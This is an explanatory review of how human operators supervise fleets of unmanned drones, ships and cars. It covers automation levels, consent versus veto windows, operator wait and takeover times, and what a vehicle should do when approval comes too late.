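# When the operator is slow to respond: human approval and autonomous action in the supervision of unmanned vehicles

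## Supervising unmanned vehicles: basic terms and a running example

An unmanned vehicle is an aircraft, ship, submarine or ground vehicle that carries no crew. An operator tells it where to go and monitors its progress from a control station, which may be a few hundred metres away or on another continent. Early systems needed several people for each vehicle. The Predator and the Shadow, two American military drones, each took two people to operate, as Cummings, Bruni and colleagues noted in *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (2007). The armed forces were already trying to make it possible for one person to run several aircraft.

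Civilian users now want the same thing. *Agentic AI for Safety-critical Multi-drone Systems* (2026), which draws on work with Danish and Spanish emergency services, describes the ideal as one operator with a fleet of drones that do the routine flying on their own and let the operator step in quickly when risk rises. In *FleetScape* (2026), six experienced drone pilots managed fleets of up to 15 drones in a simulated building inspection. *GURU* (2026) cites military field studies in which one person supervised 100 air and ground robots, though the workload repeatedly exceeded the overload threshold.

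An operator supervising many vehicles cannot watch them all at once. Eventually one will need a decision that the operator has not had time to make, so the designers must decide in advance what the vehicle will do in that case.

### Supervisory control

In supervisory control, a person sets goals and watches while a machine does the moment-to-moment steering. In simple teleoperation, the operator steers the distant vehicle with a stick and must send it a steady stream of commands. The operator of a supervised vehicle can look away because the vehicle keeps operating between commands.

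Supervisory control took its familiar form in work on undersea vehicles. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people control remote vehicles that search the seabed, recover objects and handle tools. A robot that needed no operator would have been desirable, but according to *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011), Sheridan and Verplank judged that neither the devices nor the understanding to build one existed. Supervisory control was a compromise in which the machine does the parts of the job it can and a person watches it. Sheridan and Verplank predicted that as computers improved, the need for good interaction between person and machine would "increase, not diminish".

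Sheridan later divided the supervisor's work into five roles. *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010) lists them in their usual order: the operator plans the task, instructs the machine, monitors it, intervenes when something needs correcting, and learns from the outcome. Chen and colleagues point out that the need to monitor and intervene depends on how good the planning and instruction were. If an operator has told a drone in advance what to do when its route closes, the operator may not have to intervene when that happens. Otherwise, the operator has to notice the problem in time.

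### The nested control loops

"Steering" covers several jobs that run at very different speeds. A control loop is a repeated cycle of sensing, comparing and correcting. Cummings and Mitchell, in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, describe the control of an unmanned aerial vehicle (UAV, or drone) as three such loops, one inside another.

The innermost loop handles guidance and motion. It keeps the aircraft stable and within its aerodynamic limits, and if it fails, the aircraft falls. The navigation loop surrounds it and follows the route, meets arrival times and avoids threat areas and no-fly zones (areas that aircraft may not enter). The outermost loop manages the mission and the payload, which includes the purpose of the flight, what the sensors show and whether the plan still makes sense. A further loop, which monitors the health of the aircraft's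 own systems, runs alongside these. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues draw it with a dashed line because operators attend to it irregularly, and busy operators treat it as a distant, secondary task.

Each loop depends on the ones inside it. A drone that cannot hold its heading cannot carry out even a perfect delivery plan. This limits how many aircraft one person can run, because flying by hand takes so much attention that little remains for the route and less for the mission. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues link numerous Predator crashes to operators who were overloaded or who attended to the loops in the wrong order. Cummings and Mitchell conclude that the innermost loop must be fully automatic for one person to control several aircraft. It was automatic in every multi-vehicle experiment in the 2007 review, although some organisations at the time still insisted that a human "fly" the aircraft.

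The operator of a fleet therefore usually works in the outermost loop. Navigation is the middle loop, in which software follows the route from waypoint to waypoint. When a route has to change, the operator must leave some other task to intervene.

### Five drones and a new no-fly zone

One operator supervises five delivery drones. Each follows its own route on autopilot and can stop and hover. The operator must normally approve any change of route. One of the drones is flying at 25 metres per second when it receives notice of a new no-fly zone that begins 600 metres ahead on its route. The operator is busy with another drone and has not seen the notice.

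Five is a realistic number for an experiment. In the simulator studies that Cummings, Bruni and colleagues compared, one operator could handle four or five aircraft when the software gave some help with navigation and needed the operator's approval for its mission decisions. Five is less common in civil airspace. According to *GURU*, current US rules for small drones require a waiver for one person to fly more than one aircraft at a time.

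Avoiding the new zone is a task for the navigation loop, which the operator has mostly handed over to the software. It requires no skilled flying, and the software can probably find a way round, but the drone doesn't have permission to take it.

### Ten levels of automation

Sheridan and Verplank's report also contained a ten-level table of ways to divide a decision between a person and a computer, which became the standard scale for the subject. At level 1 the person does everything. The computer offers a complete set of options at level 2, a few at level 3 and one at level 4. At level 8 it acts and informs the person only if asked, at level 9 it informs the person only if it decides to, and at level 10 it acts and ignores the person. Levels 5 to 7 matter most for a drone with an absent operator. The wording below is the short version that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000,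 as reprinted by Johnson and colleagues.

| Level | Wording | Usual name | The drone in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | "executes that suggestion if the human approves" | Management by consent | Proposes a detour and flies it only after the operator approves |
| 6 | "allows the human a restricted time to veto before automatic execution" | Management by exception | Proposes a detour and flies it unless the operator vetoes it within a set time |
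| 7 | "executes automatically, then necessarily informs the human" | No settled name | Flies the detour at once and reports it |

Under management by consent, the machine proposes an action and waits for approval. Under management by exception, it carries out the proposed action unless a person vetoes it within a set time. Authors differ slightly on which levels count as management by consent. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues combine levels 4 and 5 under the term, while Cummings and Mitchell use it only for level 5. The second definition is cleaner, because a computer at level 4 only makes a suggestion.

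Small changes in this scale's wording matter a good deal. In the 1978 original, level 6 had the computer inform the human "in plenty of time to stop it". In the later version, the human has only a "restricted time". This no longer guarantees that a veto is possible, because the window could be too short for anyone to use. Real windows have been short. Operators of the US Army's Patriot missile system in Iraq had about 15 seconds to veto an engagement, and the participants in Cummings and Mitchell's simulation had up to 30 seconds before a drone armed or fired a weapon. Level 7 has changed too. In the earlier text, the computer "necessarily" informs the human, but in the version that Chen and colleagues print, it informs the operator "as necessary". A drone built to this looser wording could change its route without ever informing the operator.

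According to Johnson and colleagues, the scale's original title limited it to "a single elemental decisive step", but researchers later applied it to whole systems and teams. Sheridan remarked that people had taken the levels more seriously than expected. A single drone can operate at several levels at once: level 10 for keeping itself upright, level 5 for changing its route, and level 1 for deciding whether a parcel is worth delivering in a storm. Earlier studies had assigned one level to the whole system, so it was unclear which loop had produced an effect. Cummings and Mitchell therefore held the two inner loops constant and varied the automation only in the mission loop.

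Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens divided a decision into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In the example, the drone can receive the notice and work out that its route crosses the zone without anyone's approval. The dispute is only about the last two stages. Regulators have also begun to treat functions separately, and the Joint Authorities for Rulemaking on Unmanned Systems (JARUS, 2023) published a method for assessing a drone operation's automation function by function.

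Ben Shneiderman goes further in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020). He argues that a single line from human control to computer control is misleading, because it implies that more of one must mean less of the other, and he proposes two separate axes. The running example supports his view. A drone that detours by itself, shows the operator the new path and obeys a cancel button is highly automated, yet leaves the operator with a lot of control. Without the button, the drone would be just as automated, but the operator would no longer have that control. Johnson and colleagues observe that level 6 of the 1978 table presupposes a way to stop the machine, yet the list of functions from which the table was built (request options, select an action, approve it, start it and so on) does not include "stop".

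### In the loop and on the loop

Policy documents mostly use two looser phrases. With a "human in the loop", the machine may not take a given action until a person approves it. With a "human on the loop", the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop or change the action.

Many writers use the first phrase far more vaguely than that. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, quote a typical definition under which any human input "at some level" would qualify, and complain that the phrase now serves to make systems sound safe. They trace the loop back to a diagram by Sheridan, in which a circuit of sensors, controller and actuators includes a remote person. In their view, the metaphor fits that kind of machine but not the software that sorts loan applications or patients, which has no such circuit. An unmanned vehicle does have one, but their distinction between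 a control loop and an information loop is still useful. An operator who receives every message from five drones is in the information loop, but whether that operator is also in the control loop depends on what a drone does before the reply arrives.

Human in the loop corresponds to levels 5 and below. Human on the loop covers level 6, and Wilson and colleagues similarly describe its usual meaning as a person being able to intervene but not having to. Level 7 is harder to place. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues group it with levels 8 to 10, reasoning that the person has no part in the decision. That is right for a missile launch, which can't be reversed. For vehicles, the test should be whether the person can still change the outcome. A drone's detour can be reversed, so an operator who hears about it promptly and can countermand it is still on the loop in a useful sense.

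All of these definitions depend on the operator paying attention. If the operator is away for a minute, a drone operating under consent doesn't take the detour, because nobody has approved it. Under exception, the drone takes the detour because nobody vetoes it, so level 6 works like level 7 with a delay. The choice between consent and exception therefore determines what the drone does when the operator doesn't respond.

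### Wait, act, or hold and ask

The drone with the no-fly zone ahead has three broad courses open to it.

The drone can wait for the operator, but it covers another 25 metres every second. If "wait" means "continue on the approved route until told otherwise", the drone will cross the boundary when the operator is too slow to answer. Waiting keeps the decision with the operator only while the drone still has room to stop or turn.

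The drone can fly round the zone without approval. This is an autonomous takeover, in which the vehicle takes an action normally reserved for the operator because no answer came, or could come, in time. (In an operator takeover, the reverse, the operator takes manual or direct control from the vehicle.) The drone will probably stay out of the zone, but the operator may have information that the drone lacks, for instance that the zone exists because a rescue helicopter is on its way and that the obvious detour crosses the helicopter's approach.

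The drone can also hold safely while it asks for approval. It brakes, hovers short of the boundary and sends the operator its proposed detour. Holding position here is a fallback manoeuvre, a limited action that somebody approved in advance and that lasts until the operator decides. On the ten-level scale, the decision to stop is at level 7 and the decision to change route is at level 5. Holding is often the best choice for a hovering drone with a full battery in empty air. But it uses up charge and puts a stationary aircraft where other traffic may not expect one. A fixed-wing drone also needs much more room to hold, because it has to circle. If the operator is still busy when the battery runs low, the drone must again either wait or act without approval, and by then it can reach fewer places.

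## Why operators notice late: divided attention, queues and boredom

A drone's request for approval can go unanswered because the operator is working on another vehicle or hasn't noticed the request. Early estimates of how many vehicles one person can run were too high because they ignored this waiting time.

### Neglect time, interaction time and fan-out

Neglect time is how long a vehicle can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to bring it back up. Fan-out, the number of vehicles one person can run, follows from the two:

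fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

Suppose each drone can fly for 60 seconds unattended and then needs 12 seconds of the operator's time. While one drone flies unattended, the operator can attend to five others for 12 seconds each, so one operator can supervise six drones in total.

The formula comes from research on ground robots. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, call it an ideal upper bound. In the example, six drones at 12 seconds each fill the whole 72-second cycle, which works only if the operator never rests and each drone needs help just as the previous one is finished. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance fell significantly once operators were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. Under that limit, the operator in the example could run only four drones.

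The number of vehicles one operator can handle, or fan-out, also depends on the task. *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* (Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues, 2016) found that an experienced operator could monitor the health of up to 15 drones, but could control the missions and cameras of no more than three.

### Adding the waiting time

Cummings and Mitchell added wait time, the time a vehicle spends needing attention that it is not yet getting. They identified three sources. A vehicle waits while the operator gets reoriented and works out what to do, it waits in a queue while the operator deals with other vehicles, and it waits when the operator has not realised that anything is wrong. They count the first of these as part of interaction time, so only the other two appear as a new term:

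fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + queueing time + unnoticed time) + 1

If each drone in the example waits 18 seconds in a queue or unnoticed, the calculation becomes 60 ÷ (12 + 18) + 1, and fan-out falls from 6 to 3. A faster control screen would not help much. Halving the interaction time to 6 seconds would raise the original estimate from 6 drones to 11 but the corrected one only from 3 to 3.5, because most of the delay occurs before the operator starts work on the drone.

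To measure these waits, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people each supervise four simulated military drones. Nine of the 12 were serving officers or officer cadets, though none had operated real drones. Each person completed two 30-minute sessions, one with seven events that called for a change of plan and one with 13. Three people used each of four displays:

- a text table of the schedule
- a graphical timeline
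- a timeline that also predicted busy periods and recommended ways to avoid them
- a timeline with management by exception for arming and firing weapons

Unnoticed time averaged 263.7 seconds, compared with 35.0 seconds for queueing and 81.5 seconds for the interaction itself. It made up 63 per cent of all waiting in the quieter session and 72 per cent in the busier one. In some cases an operator forgot to fire and left a drone circling. In others a drone flew into a threat area and the operator did not try to redirect it. These latter cases are very close to the no-fly-zone example.

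When Cummings and Mitchell put the busier session's waits into the formula, estimated capacity fell by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on the display. The smallest fall was under management by exception, where the computer handled arming and firing but the operator still had to notice, without automated help, when a route needed changing.

The display that recommended ways to avoid busy periods backfired. Its users fixated on tidying up the future schedule and lost track of what the drones were doing at the time. Most of their queueing in the busier session came from a few long queues late in that session, when several difficult changes of plan were needed.

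Three people per display is too few to rank the displays, and the differences in unnoticed time between them were not statistically significant overall. Cummings and Mitchell also had to infer what people had noticed from their mouse clicks. If a drone needed help and the operator was doing nothing, the time counted as unnoticed, even if the operator had seen the problem and was thinking about it. Nor could Cummings and Mitchell isolate the time people took to reorient themselves. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but unnoticed time was more than seven times queueing time, and a gap that large is unlikely to be an artefact of the method.

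Porat and colleagues studied an older routine in which five experienced military operators each monitored five drones by comparing 13 health readings per drone with a paper checklist. The screen showed one drone's readings at a time, and checking each drone took about five minutes. At that pace, a full round would take about 25 minutes, so a fault that appeared just after a check could go unseen for most of that time.

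### Choosing which vehicle to help

Averages also leave out the operator's choices. Crandall, Cummings and Nehme, in *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, argue that neglect time and interaction time are too crude to predict how a team will perform. They replace the two numbers with four statistical models estimated from logs of people at work. Two describe how a vehicle's condition changes, one while the operator is helping it and the other while it is left alone. The other two describe how long the operator takes to pick the next vehicle and which vehicle the operator tends to pick. A computer simulation then runs the four together to estimate how the whole team will perform.

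*Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control of Multiple Robots* (Crandall, Cummings and colleagues, 2011) found that the operator's choices mattered. Sixteen people each directed teams of two, four, six and eight simulated robots, which had eight minutes to collect 22 objects from an unfamiliar building and get out. Participants lost a point for every robot still inside at the end. The number of objects collected peaked at about six robots, while the number of robots lost kept rising with team size.

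People did worse with eight robots than with six, even though they could have left two outside. Only three people used fewer robots than they had. Most sent in too many and spent the last minute trying to get out robots that were often carrying nothing. The screen warned the operator when a robot was in danger of being left behind, but by then several needed help and the operator could deal with only one at a time.

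In a second experiment, Crandall and colleagues had the computer tell the operator which robot to help next, using a schedule calculated from their model. They concluded that such predictions should guide operators rather than dictate to them. Small changes in the situation could make the model wrong, and the operator then needed room to use judgement.

Fleets also change size during a shift. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people seven-second clips of drone swarms in which one drone vanished, and asked what colour it had been. Changes of two or four drones between clips made no clear difference to accuracy. When the swarm grew by eight or more, people did worse than when it had been that size all along. This task is very different from managing a fleet, but the result suggests caution about handing an operator a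 colleague's drones all at once.

### One person and a hundred robots

Field studies with 100 robots in OFFSET, a programme run by the US military's research agency, DARPA, look hard to reconcile with a fan-out of three or six. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) reports on the programme's final exercise, held at an army training site in November 2021, and concludes that one person can.

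The commander managed so many vehicles by directing them in groups. Wearing a virtual-reality headset, the commander chose a "tactic", such as surveying a building, and software picked suitable vehicles. The vehicles planned their own routes, tried to resolve blockages themselves and flew home when their work was done. The basic fan-out formula doesn't describe this arrangement because it applies to independent vehicles that need attention one at a time. It became relevant again whenever the commander had to select vehicles individually. One commander felt "red lined" at such times, and described having to pick out simulated drones from a launch area that also held real ones, knowing that a mistake could endanger the crew on the ground.

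Adams and colleagues estimated workload every five seconds from heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and noise, on a scale where 60 or more counted as overload. About 3 per cent of the usable estimates (377 of 12,181) reached that level, but they came in clusters. Overload occurred in eight of the 12 shifts, and the longest unbroken spell lasted four minutes and 15 seconds, while the radio network kept failing and the commander was trying to issue orders. The delivery drone in the running example would fly more than six kilometres in that time.

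Later in the same shift, some older drones began falling in strong wind just after launch. The commander's display wasn't receiving the vehicles' positions, so the commander could not start ordering that model home until about six minutes after the launch. On another occasion the display was half a minute or more out of date. "We were flying blind," one commander said. An operator whose data is missing or out of date may pay full attention and still learn of a problem late.

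The evidence has limits. Both commanders had helped to develop the system, and other people watched for safety and changed batteries. The headset prevented eye tracking, so Adams and colleagues estimated visual workload from an existing model, although the job was largely visual. Stress also seems to have inflated the estimate of physical workload. Most importantly, they measured the strain on the commander, and a moderate average does not show how long any one robot waited for help.

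### Boredom on quiet shifts

Too little work also causes trouble. In *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control*, Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues quote a Predator pilot who described most of the job as "12 hours sitting on a house trying to stay awake". Cummings and Mitchell had already noted that boredom and complacency, like overload, can reduce situation awareness, which is knowledge of what is happening around a vehicle, what it means and what will happen next.

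*Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues, 2013) describes a four-hour simulation in which the vehicles needed input only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. Participants were distracted for almost half the time. The best performer watched the screen most of the time. The second-best was distracted for almost a third of the session but scored only 1 per cent lower, because he regularly switched back to the task. Four of the top five were distracted for more than a third of the time.

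If regular switching works, perhaps a machine could prompt it. Mkrtchyan and colleagues tested this idea on nine students, who each supervised four simulated vehicles in two four-hour sessions. The required work took up 2.1 per cent of the time, or about five minutes per session, and the students were allowed laptops, books and snacks. In one session, a chime played through their headphones to draw them back to the screen, more often at some times than at others.

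The chimes did not improve performance overall. Some participants found it confusing to be reminded to watch the screen when they were already watching it. Only the most distracted person seemed to benefit. The participants were also unusually attentive. They were distracted for only 12 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent in a similar earlier experiment, and spent about seven times as long on tasks as the work required. Most scored low on a test of proneness to boredom, and there was a $250 prize for the best performance in the experiment. The chimes followed a fixed timetable, so the experiment provides little evidence about an alarm that sounds only when something has happened.

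Researchers disagree about how far laboratory findings about boredom apply to real operations. *Vigilance and Automation* (Wohleber et al., 2019) describes both positions. Hancock argues that people lose vigilance because typical laboratory displays bore them and take away their sense of control, and that real control rooms need not be designed the same way. Warm and his colleagues argue that automation itself turns operators into monitors, which makes lapses more likely however good the display is.

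An operator who looks away for a few minutes at a time can score well overall in a simulation that needs input every 10 to 30 minutes, but may still miss an urgent request. The drone approaching the no-fly zone will reach the boundary in 24 seconds, so whether the operator sees its request in time depends on when it arrives between their glances at the screen.

### When many vehicles ask at once

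Cummings has since compared drone crews with the people who monitor driverless taxis. Both can become bored when things are quiet and overwhelmed in an emergency, according to Axios' *What self-driving cars can learn from military drones*. A large example of operators being overwhelmed had occurred in San Francisco a few months earlier.

Waymo's self-driving taxis can send questions to human "fleet response" agents, as Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) explains. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation blacked out roughly 30 per cent of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request human confirmation before crossing. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but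 the outage caused "a concentrated spike" in requests. The resulting backlog delayed answers, which added to congestion on already jammed streets. Waymo had introduced the checks as a precaution in its early days, and they had worked in smaller outages.

The city's account is harsher. According to SFCTA, the county transportation authority, which reported on a March 2026 hearing on the failure, more than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes, and people had to retrieve vehicles by hand in at least 63 instances. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. The surge in requests also slowed Waymo's hotline for the emergency services. Outsiders cannot calculate how far demand exceeded the available staff, because the count of 1,500 does not separate cars waiting for an answer from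 cars stuck for other reasons, and Waymo declined to disclose how many remote operators it had per car.

A simple calculation shows why a company might think it had enough agents. If 100 cars each need a 30-second answer once every 50 minutes, then on average one car needs help at any moment. If the cars need help independently of each other, five agents are ample, because more than five cars will need help at once only about 0.05 per cent of the time.

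Suppose a power cut affects 40 of those cars, and each one requests confirmation at every dark junction, with a minute's drive between junctions. Five agents can give ten answers a minute, so each car gets one every four minutes and stands still for three of them. Keeping all 40 moving without delay would take about 20 agents. One such evening would barely change the average workload for the month.

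The staffing calculation fails because the cars no longer get into difficulty independently. A power cut, a storm, a failed radio mast or a new no-fly zone affects many vehicles at once. If all five delivery drones in the running example were 600 metres from the new zone, and the operator noticed immediately and took 12 seconds over each, the first would get its answer after 12 seconds and the second after 24, just as it reached the boundary. The fifth would wait a minute. The same operator could comfortably handle five drones if their problems came up at different times.

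Adding staff helps, but a company would have to pay most of them to sit idle on ordinary days, when they would face the boredom described above. In *Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic*, Hickert, Li and Wu (2021) conclude that preventing the need for supervision achieves more than adding supervisors. They used queueing theory to calculate how many remote supervisors a fleet of driverless cars needs for merging onto a motorway, and how likely it is that too few will be free. When the cars already on the road made room for a merging one, the need for supervision fell by orders of magnitude, and the number of supervisors per car fell as driverless cars became more common.

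Waymo's main technical fix follows the same logic. It is giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out.

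## How long an operator needs to take control after an alert

An operator who has seen a drone's request still has to work out what is happening, choose a response and send it. Published estimates of how long this takes run from under four seconds to about three minutes. Much of the spread comes from differences in the tasks studied. Some researchers timed a yes-or-no answer to a question on a screen, while others asked about captains who had to walk to the ship's bridge.

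### The steps of the delay

The delay between an alert and the vehicle's response has six parts:

response delay = alert transmission + noticing + regaining situation awareness + deciding + entering the command + transmission back

| Step | What happens | Can a better display shorten it? |
|---|---|---|
| Alert transmission | The alert travels from the vehicle to the control station | No |
| Noticing | The operator sees, hears or feels the alert | Yes, if the operator is at the desk and free to look |
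| Regaining situation awareness | The operator finds out where the vehicle is, what surrounds it and what will happen next | Partly |
| Deciding | The operator chooses a response | Partly: it can show the options, but not facts that the system lacks |
| Entering the command | The operator presses a button, draws a route or steers | Yes, if one button replaces several menus |
| Transmission back | The command travels to the vehicle | No |

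The two transmission steps are usually short, but the speed of light limits how short they can be. A geostationary satellite orbits about 36,000 kilometres up, so a radio signal takes roughly a quarter of a second to reach it and come back down. Equipment that encodes and relays the signal adds more delay.

Suppose the link to one of the delivery drones takes half a second each way. The operator notices the alert after 4 seconds, then takes 10 seconds to understand the situation, 4 to decide and 3 to enter the command. The drone receives the command after 22 seconds, two seconds before it reaches the no-fly zone and probably too late to brake. Halving the time the operator needs to understand the situation would save five seconds, while a link twice as fast would save half a second.

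Regaining situation awareness takes so long because of the out-of-the-loop problem. A pilot flying by hand has to keep track of speed, height and traffic. An operator watching software fly can go for an hour without needing this information, and then has to gather it in a hurry when the alert comes, with less recent practice at the controls. *Regaining situational awareness as a user in charge*, a report on automated cars that the UK government published, gives a range of 3 to 20 seconds across studies for drivers to recover enough awareness after a takeover request. Drivers perceive simple things quickly and need longer for more complex ones.

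The time an operator needs also depends on the operator's role. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) distinguishes a backup operator, who follows a ship's data and decides whether to step in, from a standby operator, who waits until the ship requests help. The standby operator starts out knowing almost nothing about the situation. In the 100 studies reviewed, unsafe operator actions were concentrated in handovers and emergencies.

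### Ferries with 20 or 60 seconds to spare

*Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels* (Veitch, Alsos and colleagues, 2024) tested 32 people, some ship's navigators and the others video-game players. Each supervised one or three simulated vessels, watched passively for 5 or 30 minutes, and then had 20 or 60 seconds to intervene. Participants performed worse when they supervised three vessels, when they had only 20 seconds to intervene, and when they had no decision-support system. Neither group outperformed the other. The longer wait affected how bored participants were but made little difference to their performance.

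*Analysis of human errors in human-autonomy collaboration in autonomous ships operations* (Cheng, Veitch and colleagues, 2024) gives collision figures from what appears to be the same experiment. The vessel was a virtual copy of a small passenger ferry that crosses a 100-metre canal in Trondheim, Norway. The ferry could stop by itself to let one boat pass, but this left it in the path of a second boat, so the operator had to press a button to take control and then steer clear with a joystick. Cheng and colleagues counted a takeover as timely if it came before the moment of collision.

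| Time available | Ferries supervised | Timely takeovers with an alert | Timely takeovers without an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | One | 100% | 75% |
| 20 seconds | Three | 75% | 0% |
| 60 seconds | One or three | 100% | 100% |

When people supervised three ferries and had 20 seconds to take control, none did so in time without an alert. With an alert, 75 per cent did, probably because it helped them find the right ferry. They had to switch the main view between ferries, whereas people supervising one ferry could keep it in view throughout. With 60 seconds, everyone took control in time even without an alert.

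Each percentage comes from only a few sessions, because the 32 participants were spread over eight combinations of conditions. The three-ferry condition also had heavier traffic, with 15 boats in the canal instead of fewer than ten, so its results could reflect supervising more ferries, watching more boats, or both.

### Inland vessels and merchant ships

Twenty seconds also seems too short for larger vessels. The first experimental results on highly automated inland vessels suggest takeover times of more than 20 seconds even in simplified scenarios (Shyshova and colleagues, 2024, cited in Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025, *Foundation models on the bridge*). A real river would presumably give the operator more to take in, so it is safer to treat 20 seconds as a minimum than as a typical value.

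When something goes wrong on a ship, the junior officer on watch calls the captain to the bridge. From the captain's point of view, the ship has been running itself until then. In *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*, Wróbel, Formela and colleagues (2025) asked 47 master mariners, who hold a captain's licence, how long they needed to reach the bridge and understand the situation well enough to make decisions. The average answer was 2.9 minutes in an emergency and 6.1 minutes for a routine call, and the longest answers were 10 and 30 minutes. The correlation between experience and the time needed was almost exactly zero.

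The captains also described real calls. They needed about 3.2 minutes to respond to their most recent emergency, with 10.3 minutes available, and 3.1 minutes to respond to their most stressful one, with 8.1 available. They took about as long to respond when they had less time. Wróbel and colleagues suggest that captains always come as quickly as they can and find out how urgent the problem is when they arrive, which would mean they can't come any faster in the worst cases.

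These figures come from memory and include a walk that an operator at a desk would not have to make, so they cannot be applied directly to a control room. But the captains' ratings of the information they received are relevant to any remote operator. In the 37 most stressful cases, they judged the officer's handover effective 27 times and the bridge's alarms effective only 18 times. In 11 cases they considered the alarms useless. An operator who takes over an uncrewed ship has no officer on board to explain what looks odd or answer questions, and has to start with whatever the automation displays.

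### A ground vehicle that stops and asks

The shortest times for remote supervision come from *Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Andersson and Othman, 2026), a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology. The 33 participants watched videos of an unmanned ground vehicle on a supply run, with a drone flying about ten seconds ahead. When the vehicle stopped at a narrow passage beside a parked truck or stacked logs, participants chose whether to let it continue autonomously or to take over. They took an average of 3.6 seconds to choose, with a standard deviation of 3.1 seconds.

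In some of the videos, the drone's earlier picture showed an obstacle on the route while the vehicle's own camera showed a clear path. Participants chose to take over in 31.8 per cent of these cases, compared with 7.6 per cent when the two pictures agreed. They did not take significantly longer to decide. The path was clear in all the cases that Andersson and Othman analysed, so outdated pictures prompted many unnecessary interventions.

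Several participants were unsure how old the drone's picture was, and two thought that the drone was following the vehicle. Andersson and Othman recommend showing the time difference on the screen. This would help operators regain situation awareness because they would not have to work out the picture's age themselves. It would not show whether somebody had moved the truck since the drone passed.

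The 3.6 seconds cover much less than an operator takeover. The vehicle had already stopped, and the video ended as soon as the participant chose, so nobody had to drive. In the log scenario, the drone's earlier picture also appeared a few seconds before the request, which let people start thinking before timing began. The result reasonably indicates how quickly an attentive person can answer a simple question about a stationary vehicle.

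### Cars and airliners

Researchers have far more data on cars. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on drivers who take over from automation. It cites a 2019 meta-analysis of 520 takeover cases by Zhang and colleagues (a different Zhang from the ship review). The average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, but the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

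Some experiments in the review help to separate the steps. In one, young drivers who were not on the phone took 2.58 seconds to respond in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic. A phone conversation added less than 0.4 seconds at any traffic level. Heavier traffic delayed drivers more than the phone conversation did because it gave them more to understand before they acted. In another experiment, drivers on the phone took 2.56 seconds to respond to a visual alert, and adding sound and vibration reduced this to 2.22 seconds. The better alert helped these drivers, who were sitting at the wheel, much less than an alert helps someone supervising three ferries.

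A car driver has several advantages over a remote operator. The driver is responsible for one vehicle, can feel it move, sees the road directly and has the controls within reach. Takeover times for car drivers are therefore more useful as a lower limit for drone operators than as an estimate.

Aviation offers a similar lower limit. TCAS, the collision-avoidance system on airliners, instructs the pilot to climb or descend, and its designers assume that the pilot begins to comply within five seconds. That pilot is in the cockpit and does not have to choose the manoeuvre. A remote pilot who receives a warning without an instruction also has to decide which way to turn, and the radio link adds delay in both directions.

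### A first input and a good decision

Researchers usually measure takeover time up to the driver's first input. The international standard that Liang and colleagues cite measures it from the takeover request to the start of manual driving, but researchers differ on when manual driving starts. Some choose the moment the driver's hands return to the wheel. Liang and colleagues prefer the first deliberate input, commonly detected when the steering wheel turns by more than two degrees or the brake pedal moves by more than 10 per cent. They point out that the time drivers take to get their hands and feet ready hardly changes from one scenario to another, probably because it is largely reflex. That time is therefore a poor measure of how long a driver needs to understand a difficult situation.

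In the ferry experiment, operators who took control before a collision often did so when the boats were already too close to each other. Cheng and colleagues set the safe distance at the combined length of the two vessels, or about 15 metres. With 60 seconds available, everyone took control before the collision, but only about 69 per cent did so at a safe distance. With 20 seconds, about 63 per cent took control before the collision, and only 20 per cent did so at a safe distance. Ten sessions ended in a collision before the operator took control, and three more ended in a collision after the operator had taken control.

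People also adjust their speed to the time they have. According to Liang and colleagues, drivers with little time take over faster but perform worse, and some overreact. With more time, drivers take over more slowly and perform better, up to a point. Beyond that, extra time brings little benefit, and drivers may mistake an early request for a false alarm. It is therefore risky to treat a short average takeover time from an emergency experiment as all the time drivers need, because some of them were fast only because they had to be.

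For the delivery drone, a first input could be a tap on "approve" before the operator has looked at the detour. The recorded response time would be very short, but it would not show whether the operator knew about the rescue helicopter on the other side of the zone. Most takeover experiments do not measure anything like that knowledge.

### Why the slowest answers matter most

The distribution of takeover times has a long tail on the slow side, because nobody can respond in less than zero seconds but some people take several times longer than usual. Liang and colleagues found this pattern in several studies and warn that a time budget based on the mean leaves slower drivers with too little time. *A method to assess the safety implications of authority transitions* criticizes the usual comparison of takeover time with time budget for assuming that all drivers perceive and react at the same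 speed.

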